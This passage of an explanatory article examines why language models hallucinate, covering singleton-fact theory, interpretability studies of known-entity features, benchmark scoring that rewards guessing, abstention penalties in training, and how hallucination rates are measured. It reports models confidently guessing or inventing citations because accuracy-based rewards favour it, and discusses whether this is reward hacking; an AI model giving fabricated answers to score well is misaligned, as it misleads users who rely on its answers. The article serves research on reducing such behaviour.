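The guarantee applies to pretrained models and to questions that come up as often in use as in training. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this match is unrealistic and expect that a mismatch could raise error rates. But if users mostly ask about celebrities, whose birthdays appear many times in the training data, they will see fewer errors than the singleton rate suggests.

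### Errors from a poorly suited model

A model can also fail on a question when the training data contain everything needed to answer it. One example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the two words before it. Kalai and colleagues give it two sentences to finish: "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…". The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind", but in both cases the model must predict the next word from "out of" alone. If it gives "her" a probability of 70% and "his" 30%, it is wrong 30% of the time on the first sentence and 70% on the second. The average error rate is 50% for any such split, and more training data will not lower it.

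Kalai and colleagues express this through opt(G), the lowest is-it-valid error rate that any judge built from a given type of model can achieve. For questions with exactly one right answer and at least C choices, they prove that

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt(G)

This formula does not include calibration. With two choices and an opt(G) of one half, the value for a judge that can't tell the sentences apart, the formula gives the trigram model's 50%. "She was out of his mind" is more a grammatical error than a hallucination, but the same reasoning applies to false statements.

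The letter-counting errors of modern chatbots have a similar source. A language model receives "DEEPSEEK" as a few tokens, perhaps D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes the letters hard to count. OpenAI reports that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly found one D. DeepSeek-V3, which answered directly, said 2 or 3. If the two models had similar training data, as OpenAI assumes, missing information cannot explain the difference.

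Invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination, even though publications are rarely singletons. A paper's title seems as arbitrary as a birthday, since nobody could work it out from other titles, but it may appear on the author's web page, in a CV, on a publisher's site and in the reference lists of later papers. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum hallucination rate.

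Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may be a poor way to store titles. A database filled from the same training data would return them exactly, whereas a network has to reconstruct them from its weights. The suggestion is reasonable, but they do not measure how often real references appear in training data, and an obscure paper might well appear there only once.

Other causes can add to these two. Models copy falsehoods or learn misleading patterns from their training data. They can make mistakes on unusual versions of familiar questions, such as whether a pound of feathers weighs more than a pound of lead. Some problems, such as decrypting a message without the key, have a definite answer that is impractical to compute.

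### Testing the singleton theory

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the theory on models small enough to control completely. The paper calls singletons "monofacts". *PNAS* published it in February 2026.

Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. The training data were film facts from the IMDb database, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied how often each fact was repeated, trained each model on 10,000 samples and had it generate the same number of new statements. Any statement outside the full set of true facts counted as a hallucination. As the share of monofacts rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

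For perfectly calibrated models, the theory would have predicted a hallucination rate close to the monofact share. The actual rate was lower because miscalibration, which the formula subtracts, also rose with the monofact share. Miao and Kearns did not try to confirm the formula's exact coefficients, which varied by type of model.

Miao and Kearns then tested whether deliberate miscalibration would reduce hallucination, as the theory allows. They fine-tuned four older transformer models, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on 10,000 synthetic biographies. (A transformer is the type of neural network behind current chatbots.) In one run with T5-Small, 27.65% of the facts were monofacts. Late in training, they repeated a randomly chosen 5% of the examples ten times each, and hallucination fell by about 40%.

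A separate test measured how often the model gave a wrong answer when prompted for a specific fact, such as a named person's birthday. This error rate stayed roughly the same after examples were repeated. Without the repetition, it would have kept falling slowly, but the model would have hallucinated more. Repeating examples makes the model more likely to produce facts it has learned well and less likely to produce uncertain ones, much like the model that recites 800 birthdays.

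In GPT-2, the remedy of repeating examples reduced hallucination by 8–10% when applied early in training but increased it when applied late. Repetition may also make the model bring up the repeated facts too often. The results support the direction of the theory, but models this small, trained on artificial biographies, can't show how much of a modern chatbot's hallucination comes from singletons. The review also wasn't wholly independent. The paper lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of the Georgia Institute of Technology, initials and affiliations that match those of Kalai and Vempala, whose theorem the paper tests.

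### Familiar names and missing answers

The statistical theory treats a model as a list of probabilities and does not explain how the model computes them. Other researchers have studied that computation directly. As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers. A tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks these lists into "features", patterns that each tend to become active for something recognisable, such as sports or French text. Researchers can then strengthen or weaken a feature and see how the model's answer changes.

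Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an item "known" if the model got at least two details about it right and "unknown" if it got every detail wrong, and they discarded the rest.

Across all four types, some features were active almost exclusively on known items and others almost exclusively on unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and another on the nonexistent "Turquoise Submarine".

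The features also affected the models' behavior. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown items. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model refused to answer almost every time. When they removed the model's ability to represent that feature, refusals dropped sharply. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it made the model invent details about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

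Ferrando and colleagues had found these features in the base model, before any training to refuse. Post-training seems to have repurposed an existing familiarity signal.

In the Transformer Circuits Thread (2025), Anthropic's researchers report a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their method traces which features activate or suppress others on a single prompt. They made up a person called Michael Batkin and asked which sport he plays. When they had the model continue plain text, as a base model would, it answered pickleball. In its usual role as an assistant, it responded that it was sorry but could find no record of him.

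When the model acts as an assistant, its "can't answer" features are active by default. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and allow the model to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for an unfamiliar name, Batkin, the model named a sport apparently at random, sometimes chess.

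The mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but lacks the answer. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, who is less famous. The "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer that question too. Recognizing the name had apparently switched off the refusal. This might also help explain why models invent references, since people tend to ask about well-known authors.

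These are studies of single prompts, so they cannot show how many hallucinations arise this way. Unexpectedly, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan, and many interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity. Anthropic's researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

### Ignorance and error despite knowledge

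The Karpathy answer seems to come from a lack of information, at least about which papers he wrote. But a model can also give a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly. Simhi and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should separate these two kinds of hallucination. More information can fix the first kind, but it is less likely to help a model that already has the right answer and fails to produce it.

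Random sampling can make a model give a wrong answer even when it assigns the correct one the highest probability. Suppose a model gives the correct year a probability of 70% and software picks the answer by a weighted random draw. The model will be wrong in about three out of ten attempts. Errors also depend on the task. Miao and Kearns point out that a model may recall facts well when prompted for them one at a time and still produce many false statements when it writes freely.

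A tester can look for this kind of error by asking the same question several times and in several ways. If the right answer keeps appearing, the model has probably learned it. But a model may also guess correctly, so the test does not clearly separate what it has learned from what it has not. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own "known" and "unknown" labels.

They also looked for signs of an error before the model wrote its answer. Using only questions that the chat model Gemma 2B did not refuse, they found a feature that tended to be more active before wrong answers than before right ones. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to phrases about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Its AUROC was 73.2, meaning that it is more active before a randomly chosen wrong answer than before a randomly chosen right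 one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model therefore answered even though its internal state contained some information about the likely error. A signal this weak would miss many errors and raise many false alarms, so it would not be enough on its own to determine when a model should abstain.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable because they start from different assumptions. The proof in *Hallucination is Inevitable* counts an abstention as a hallucination unless it is the one correct output. Its conclusion is very general but rather weak, because one failure among billions of questions would satisfy it. The proof does not show how often ordinary users will encounter a hallucination.

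OpenAI replies with a counterexample. A developer could combine a calculator with a database of questions and answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and have the system say "I don't know" to everything else. This system would never hallucinate. The reply assumes that abstaining is not an error, that the system may abstain without limit, and that the database is correct. OpenAI is right if hallucination means plausible false content.

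Kalai and colleagues proved that hallucination is unavoidable under narrower conditions. The model must be well calibrated in their sense and must face questions whose validity it cannot judge. Pretraining tends to make a model well calibrated, but later training can make it less so, for example by making it decline to answer more often than people do in the texts it learned from. Santosh Vempala, a co-author of the OpenAI preprint, said in a talk on it that such training could in principle eliminate hallucination.

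In theoretical work cited by OpenAI, Kalavasis and colleagues, and separately Kleinberg and Mullainathan, show that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid texts or fail to produce some valid ones. The database with a calculator avoids hallucination by failing to produce most valid texts. It can't write a letter or summarise a report, so few people would use it in place of a chatbot.

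A useful system has to limit hallucinations without declining too many questions it could have answered. How well it can do this depends on how well it detects gaps in its knowledge, and that detection can fail, as it did in the Karpathy answer. It also depends on whether developers reward the system for abstaining, and a test scored on accuracy gives them no reason to do so.

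## Why accuracy rewards guessing

Developers already have methods that make a model hallucinate less. Kalai and colleagues think these methods haven't solved the problem partly because developers judge them by accuracy, and a model that stops guessing usually loses accuracy. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Accuracy gives a wrong answer zero points, and it gives "I don't know" zero points too.
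2. Some guess always has a chance of being right.
3. Abstaining therefore never gives the highest expected accuracy.
4. Developers select and tune their models using accuracy and similar scores.
5. Guessing therefore survives training.

Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining can't maximise expected accuracy on a benchmark that marks answers this way. They also read the rules of ten benchmarks to find out how they mark answers. They support their claims about developers and about what survives training with reasoning and examples, but not with measurements.

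### The proof

The proof of Observation 1 concerns a test-taker who isn't sure which answers the grader will accept. The grader gives 0 to every abstention and either 0 or 1 to every other response, with at least one response receiving 1. The number of plausible responses is finite. Since at least one must be correct, the test-taker's probabilities that each response is correct add up to at least 1, so at least one response has a probability above zero. Its expected score is therefore also above zero, while an abstention scores zero.

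Guessing raises expected accuracy however small the chance of being right. A model with no information about someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing the date. Over 3,650 such questions, it would average ten correct answers and 3,640 false birthdays. A model that declines to answer all of them would get no points and rank lower on accuracy.

The proof applies only to questions that have an acceptable answer other than "I don't know". Some benchmarks deliberately include questions that don't. For example, one question in BBQ, a test for social bias, describes a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell.

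OpenAI argues that better models won't remove the incentive to guess either, because some questions have no answer that a model could find, however well it searches or reasons. Accuracy on realistic questions will therefore stay below 100%, and on the questions a model can't answer, guessing will still score at least as well as declining to answer.

### Two models on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues tested two of OpenAI's smaller models, GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini, on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. They asked the questions first as written, then again with an added instruction that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

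| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, with 20.6% right against 16.0%, but it also gets 76.8% wrong against 20.8%. That is about twelve extra wrong answers for each extra right one. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, GPT-5-mini scores 16.0 − 20.8L per 100 questions and o4-mini scores 20.6 − 76.8L. The scores are equal when L is 4.6/56.0, or about 0.08, so deducting a tenth of a point per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

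If each error subtracts a full point, the scores are −4.8 and −56.2. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would score zero, which is higher than either model.

The second run shows that GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy didn't come from knowing less. Once both models had the instruction to guess, it was slightly the more accurate of the two. It attempted about 62 points more of the questions than before and got about 6 points more of them right, so roughly one in eleven of the additional answers was correct. (OpenAI's 2025 announcement gives figures from a different run of the same pair, with a gap of two points in accuracy and the same pattern.)

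Some of o4-mini's errors may not be guesses. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a wrong answer may be a misconception the model learned, or a valid answer missing from the answer key.

### How large a penalty

Suppose a model has a probability p of being right. If it answers, it gains 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p. Its expected score is

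p − L(1 − p)

An abstention scores zero, so answering pays only if this is above zero, which rearranges to

p > L/(1 + L)

| Error penalty L | Answer only if confidence is above |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

A model with 60% confidence in its answer should give it when L is 1, because answering would gain 0.2 points on average. When L is 3, it should abstain, because answering would lose 0.6 points on average.

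In the river exam, if each wrong answer loses L points, the guesser scores 8 − 2L and the abstainer scores 8, so any penalty puts the abstainer ahead. If the abstainer had learned one fact fewer and scored 7, it would still come first with a penalty above half a point.

An examiner can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving credit for abstaining. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), which is equivalent to an error penalty of L = t/(1 − t) with a confidence threshold of t. Kalai and colleagues mostly use this version because people find it easier to follow. For example, if a blank earns 75% credit, guessing raises the expected score only when the test-taker is more than 75% sure.

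Examiners have long deducted marks for wrong answers, and in 1970 C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for rejecting uncertain cases. Choosing the penalty L is harder. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses L = 1 and calls the result the "net score". This is a reasonable default, but it can't suit every question because some errors do more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing a weight limit for a lift does more harm than inventing an acronym, and that overstating the limit is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student to study.

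A penalty also discourages only answers in which the model has too little confidence. If a model is 95% confident in a common misconception, answering still has a higher expected score than abstaining by its own estimate, even at L = 9. Penalties can reduce guessing, but they don't correct errors that a model has learned.

### Ten influential benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues examined four popular leaderboards in June 2025 to see how common all-or-nothing marking is. Two of them, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing benchmarks. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, each rank models on a single benchmark. SWE-bench has 2,294 programming problems from real software projects, and Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of fields. Together they covered ten different benchmarks.

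Nine benchmarks give essentially no credit for "I don't know". Some are multiple-choice tests without that option, and others compare a final answer with an answer key. SWE-bench gives an admission of uncertainty the same failing score as a faulty program.

The exception was WildBench, in which another language model rates replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even this scoring may reward guessing over admitting ignorance. The instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, which would cover most admissions of ignorance, and 5 or 6 to a "fair" reply with factual errors or hallucinations.

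Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and the Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025. HELM's wider collection contains tests that do accept "I don't know". But companies advertised their models' scores on these ten. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, included results on Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-bench and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Because accuracy scores reward guessing, OpenAI wants to change how existing benchmarks score answers. It doubts that new hallucination tests will help much, since a model that improves on one of them but slips on dozens of accuracy tests will look worse overall.

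At least one ranking that people often use to compare new models, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, now counts hallucination in its overall score. The index combines nine evaluations. According to Sebastian Raschka (2026), version 5.0 gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, and 5% to the "non-hallucination rate" on the same test. A model that stops guessing can therefore gain some points on the index, though accuracy on that test still counts for twice as much.

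### Putting the penalty in the question

Evaluators usually apply a penalty for wrong answers only when they add up the scores, so the model's prompt does not include it. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question. They call a question that states its scoring rule an "open rubric" and one that does not a "closed rubric". Students usually take exams under open rubrics, since they know whether a wrong answer loses marks.

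In February 2026 they tested whether this would change which systems look best. Four frontier models answered all of SimpleQA, first alone and then with a consistency check, in which the model answers each question twice and judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the system returns the first answer; otherwise it returns "I don't know". A model that invents a birthday will often invent a different one when asked again, as DeepSeek-V3 did when OpenAI's researchers asked it for Adam Kalai's.

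The table gives the average score per question without the check and with it. At L = 0 the score is plain accuracy.

| Model | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
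| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check, because under the closed rubric it lowered every model's accuracy by between 3 and 13 points. But the check also prevented many errors. Judging from GPT-5's scores, its wrong answers fell from about 44% of the questions to about 14%.

With L = 1, the check raised every score, whether or not the model knew about the penalty, so the penalty alone makes the check worth adopting. The advantage of the open rubric appears at L = 0, where the check no longer lowers accuracy. That comparison slightly favors the open rubric, because the check works differently when the instructions tell the model never to abstain. The system then asks the model to pick the better of its two answers.

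Telling the models to guess also raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 37% to 46%, while GPT-5's barely changed. GPT-5's lead shrank from twelve points on the ordinary test to four when both were told to guess, so much of the original gap came from Claude declining to answer more often.

All four models generally abstained more as the stakes and the stated threshold rose, with one exception, but they still did not abstain enough. Without the check, each scored below zero at L = 3 and L = 9, so always abstaining would have scored higher.

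The experiment shows which system a given score would favour, but not that any developer would act on that score. The scores also don't reflect the computation needed for the check, which takes three calls to the model for each question.

People rarely tell a chatbot how much a wrong answer would matter to them. Kalai and colleagues accept this and grant that closed rubrics are closer to real use. But they argue that an open rubric tests whether a model can adjust its caution at all, and that it spares examiners from guessing how much an error matters. They suggest that closed questions with penalties suited to the context could test whether a model judges the stakes correctly on its own. That would be closer to what users need, but someone would first have to agree on how harmful each kind of error is.

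### Calibration error is a different quantity

Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy. Each model states how confident it is in its answers, and calibration error measures how far that confidence is from the share of answers that are right. When Kalai and colleagues reviewed the benchmark, most models had calibration errors above 70%. They give two counterexamples showing that calibration error is not a reliable measure of hallucination.

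- A model answers every question wrongly and reports 0% confidence each time. Its calibration error is zero, and every answer is a hallucination.
- A model answers every question correctly and also reports 0% confidence each time. Its calibration error is 100%, and it never hallucinates.

A model that reports 30% confidence in every answer can be perfectly calibrated while 70% of its answers are false. Reporting low confidence helps readers who take it into account, but many don't, and they would be better off if the system withheld the answer.

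### Putting the penalty in the training

If guessing comes from the reward, changing the reward should change how much a model guesses. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested this in *Honesty over Accuracy*. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems normally gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. They instead gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong answer, and trained separate copies of a small model with different values of L.

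The first problems were logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With L = 1, wrong answers fell below 2%. The model declined about 60% of the hard puzzles but only about 10% of the easy ones, so it hadn't simply become reluctant to answer. With L = 20, it declined every puzzle.

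They then trained a larger model on competition mathematics. The shares below for correct answers at L = 10 and for abstentions at L = 1 are each 100% minus the other published shares at the same L.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | Almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% |
| 10 | About 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

These figures partly support the complaint that a model is less useful when it often declines to answer. Training with L = 1 reduced correct answers by one point and wrong answers by about five, a trade most users would accept. Training with L = 10 reduced correct answers by about 26 points and wrong answers by fewer than nine. That trade makes sense only where an error does far more harm than a missing answer, so someone who wants help with a crossword would rather have the guesses.

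Mohamadi and colleagues suggest passing a declined question to a less cautious model. A chain of five models, from the most cautious to one trained with no penalty, answered 90.0% of the mathematics problems correctly and 10.0% wrongly, so most of the errors avoided by declining returned. Without the last model, the chain answered 88.5% correctly and 6.9% wrongly.

Training of this kind can also lead a model, early on, into what *KARL* (2026) calls an "abstention trap". A common method of reinforcement learning has the model answer the same question several times and favours the responses that score above the group's average. A model that is still bad at a task produces many groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In those groups the abstentions always score above the average, so the model learns to abstain before it has found any right answers. Once every response in a group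 is "I don't know", all the scores are equal and learning stops.

Several methods try to avoid this by adjusting the reward. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a model that searches for information receives a larger reward for declining a question when its estimated chance of success is lower. The method also reduces that reward when the model starts to decline too often. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues found in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) that moderate rewards for abstaining could cut wrong answers substantially without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

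### Following the stakes or following the wording

A model that abstains more when a prompt mentions penalties may be responding to the size of the penalty or just to the mention of abstaining. The evidence on this is not encouraging for open rubrics.

Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 frontier models questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, and told them that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. But the models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of the questions, and their error rates hardly changed as the penalty rose.

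This conflicts with the SimpleQA experiment, in which models did abstain more as the stakes rose. The wording of the rubric probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because Kalai and colleagues got similar results in a small test of a version with penalties. The kind of question may matter more. A model may have some internal sign that it never learned a vice president's dates, but none that it has made a mistake in a calculation.

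In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) separated the effect of the wording from that of the stakes. The main test used the same rubric as Kalai and colleagues on 12 versions of four openly published models, all much smaller than frontier systems. Moon varied the stated threshold and, separately, added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain".

| Prompt | Abstained at 50% threshold | At 75% | At 90% |
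| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rubric alone | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Rubric and "I abstain" line | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The models abstained far more often with the added line, but changing the threshold had almost no effect. With the rubric alone, they abstained slightly less as the threshold rose, which is the opposite of what the rule requires. With the added line, the abstention rate was 93%, which left little room for it to rise further. But Moon found nearly the same flat pattern in four other open models, which abstained on between 38% and 66% of the questions with the added line.

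The models didn't know how likely they were to be right, and they also made little use of that probability when they were told it. In a further test, Moon showed each model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.04.

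Training on stated thresholds gave only limited control over when models abstained. Moon trained one of the models to answer or abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90% and then tested it at others. It answered fewer questions at 30% than at 50%, although a lower threshold should lead a model to answer more. At 75% it answered only 1% of the questions, but it answered more than 93% when Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model on many stated penalties, and its abstention rate varied by only 8 points across the range, compared with 34 points for models trained on one penalty each. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports a training method that gives fine control through a stated target, so the problem may be solvable.

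One alternative is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert the reply into a probability, and had a program withhold answers whose probability was below the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, the program let through 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. The "I abstain" line let through only 7%. But the conversion didn't always work on a new set of questions. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another at a threshold of 75%, the system scored worse than one that always abstains.

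These results weaken the case for using open rubrics to control today's models, at least small ones, but open rubrics can still be a good test even if models fail it. Evaluators should check whether the abstention rate changes with the stated penalty and whether models abstain on the right questions, because a single line in the prompt could produce a high abstention rate.

### Disputes over the cause

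Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the idea that incentives explain hallucination. They argue that a transformer only continues patterns in text and has no representation of what it knows, so it can't tell when to abstain. "I don't know" is, in their view, just another pattern to reproduce. They conclude that only an outside system that checks claims against a trusted source can stop hallucination.

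Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of hallucinations to the statistics of pretraining and use incentives to explain why later training fails to remove them, so part of this criticism is aimed at a position OpenAI doesn't hold. The evidence also suggests that models do have something to base an abstention on. Ferrando and colleagues found internal features that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones and affect whether a model refuses to answer. In Mohamadi and colleagues' study, models declined far more hard puzzles than easy ones, and the answers they still gave were more often right.

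The critique's stronger point is that this self-knowledge is limited. Moon's results and the Karpathy example both show models answering when they shouldn't, and no reward can make a model act on a signal it doesn't have. An outside checker doesn't need that signal, but it can only check claims its source covers.

A more serious gap is that nobody has measured the link between leaderboards and the behaviour of commercial models. OpenAI concedes in its announcement that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Naboulsi (2026) observes in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* that Kalai and colleagues name both ignorance and incentives as causes but don't run an experiment to separate them.

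Naboulsi put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to 12 versions of openly available models at different stages of training. Invented citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations sharply increased the inventions in post-trained models but not in the original base models. This could be expected if post-training had rewarded answers that look well sourced, but also if it had simply taught the models to follow instructions. Naboulsi had predicted that the increase would be largest where the incentive to invent was greatest, but it wasn't. He concludes that proof would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

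Mohamadi and colleagues changed the reward in their experiment and showed that it can determine how often a model guesses. They tested small models on puzzles, mathematics and medical questions, so their results support a link between reward and guessing but don't show whether public leaderboards influence what developers reward. OpenAI's own example gives mixed evidence on that influence. The company released GPT-5-mini even though it scored lower on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini, so accuracy on that test can't have been decisive.

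Readers may also discount the argument because three of the four people who wrote the *Nature* paper work or have worked for OpenAI, and blaming benchmarks shifts some responsibility away from the companies that build the models. The fourth, Santosh Vempala, declares no competing interests. Anyone can check the proof, and the code and questions for the SimpleQA results are public, so the affiliation matters little for either. It matters more for the claim that developers tune their models to accuracy scores, because the companies hold the evidence that would settle it.

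## How hallucination rates are measured

A hallucination rate is a number of hallucinated outputs divided by some total, and evaluators use different totals. The choice can change the figure severalfold for the same set of answers. In Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA experiment, GPT-5-mini declined most of the plain questions, while o4-mini answered nearly all of them. Simple arithmetic turns their results into three different rates for each model:

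| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All questions | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Questions attempted | 56.5% | 78.9% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 24.8% | 96.7% |

The share of all questions that a model answers falsely predicts how many false answers a user will get from a thousand similar questions. A user deciding whether to trust an answer they have just received needs the share of attempted questions that the model answers falsely. GPT-5-mini looks much worse by that measure, because more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. A third measure takes only the questions a model didn't answer correctly and calculates how often it gave a false answer to them.

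A long response can contain many claims, so evaluators must also choose whether to measure the hallucination rate per claim or per response. If a model writes ten summaries with 20 claims each, and three of the summaries contain one false claim each, its hallucination rate is 1.5% of claims or 30% of summaries.

Measuring hallucinations per summary instead of per claim also affects which models look better. If each claim has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others, a summary with ten claims has about a 10% chance of containing at least one false claim, and a summary with 30 claims has about a 26% chance. A model can therefore lower its rate per summary just by making fewer claims.

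### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual recall that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis still runs. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative publications, then revised or removed any that were ambiguous or depended on the wording of one source. For example, it revised "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" into a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Jackson and colleagues also tested models from several companies on the questions and used the results to keep the set difficult.

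The model under test gets no documents and no search tool. It is told to give only the answer, and that admitting ignorance is better than answering incorrectly. These instructions are close to an open rubric, although they don't include the size of the penalty for a wrong answer.

A second model then compares each response with the reference answer and gives it one of four grades. For a question about the heat content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the tested model isn't certain of the value counts as not attempted.

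If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, the benchmark's three main measures are:

- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score deducts one point for each error (L = 1). The denominator of the hallucination rate excludes correct answers but includes partially correct ones, which don't count as hallucinations. A model can therefore lower its rate by giving a rounded figure when it is unsure of the exact one.

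In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of its benchmark, which has 3,000 questions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The new version dropped questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models, so most scores fell even though the models had not changed. Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

A different model leads on each of the three measures. The table uses figures from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* as of 1 November 2026. Entries marked with an asterisk are calculated from those figures, which the company rounds to whole numbers.

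| Model | Accuracy | Net score | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 46 | About 69%* | About 22%* |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | About 59%* | 54 | 11% | About 5%* |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Under 50%* | 46 or lower* | 4% | At most about 4%* |

Fable 5.1's share of wrong answers is its accuracy minus its net score, or 68 − 46 = 22%. Carbon has a net score of 54, so if it gets w% of the questions wrong, it gets (54 + w)% right and fails to answer the other (46 − w)% correctly. Its hallucination rate of 11% is the share of that remainder it got wrong, so w = 0.11 × (46 − w), which makes w about 4.6. Argon is not among the top three on net score, so its net score is at most 46, the third-place score. With a hallucination rate of 4%, its accuracy must therefore be below 50%.

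Fable 5.1 therefore gives nearly five times as many wrong answers as Carbon, but it also answers about nine more questions per hundred correctly. Which model is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If each wrong answer loses L points, Fable 5.1 scores 68 − 22L and Carbon about 58.6 − 4.6L, so Carbon scores higher when L is above about half a point. The net score alone does not show this trade-off, because a model with 46% right and none wrong would have the same score as Fable 5.1.

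Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, cites a 7 November update of the benchmark for a rate of 4.2%, much lower than the 11% that Artificial Analysis lists on its own page for Carbon's "High" reasoning setting. The lower figure could come from another setting, a later run or a mix-up with Argon. It is close to Carbon's wrong answers as a share of all questions. The 11% is the safer figure because the company that ran the test published it and specified the setting.

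### Why the lowest rate may not be the best

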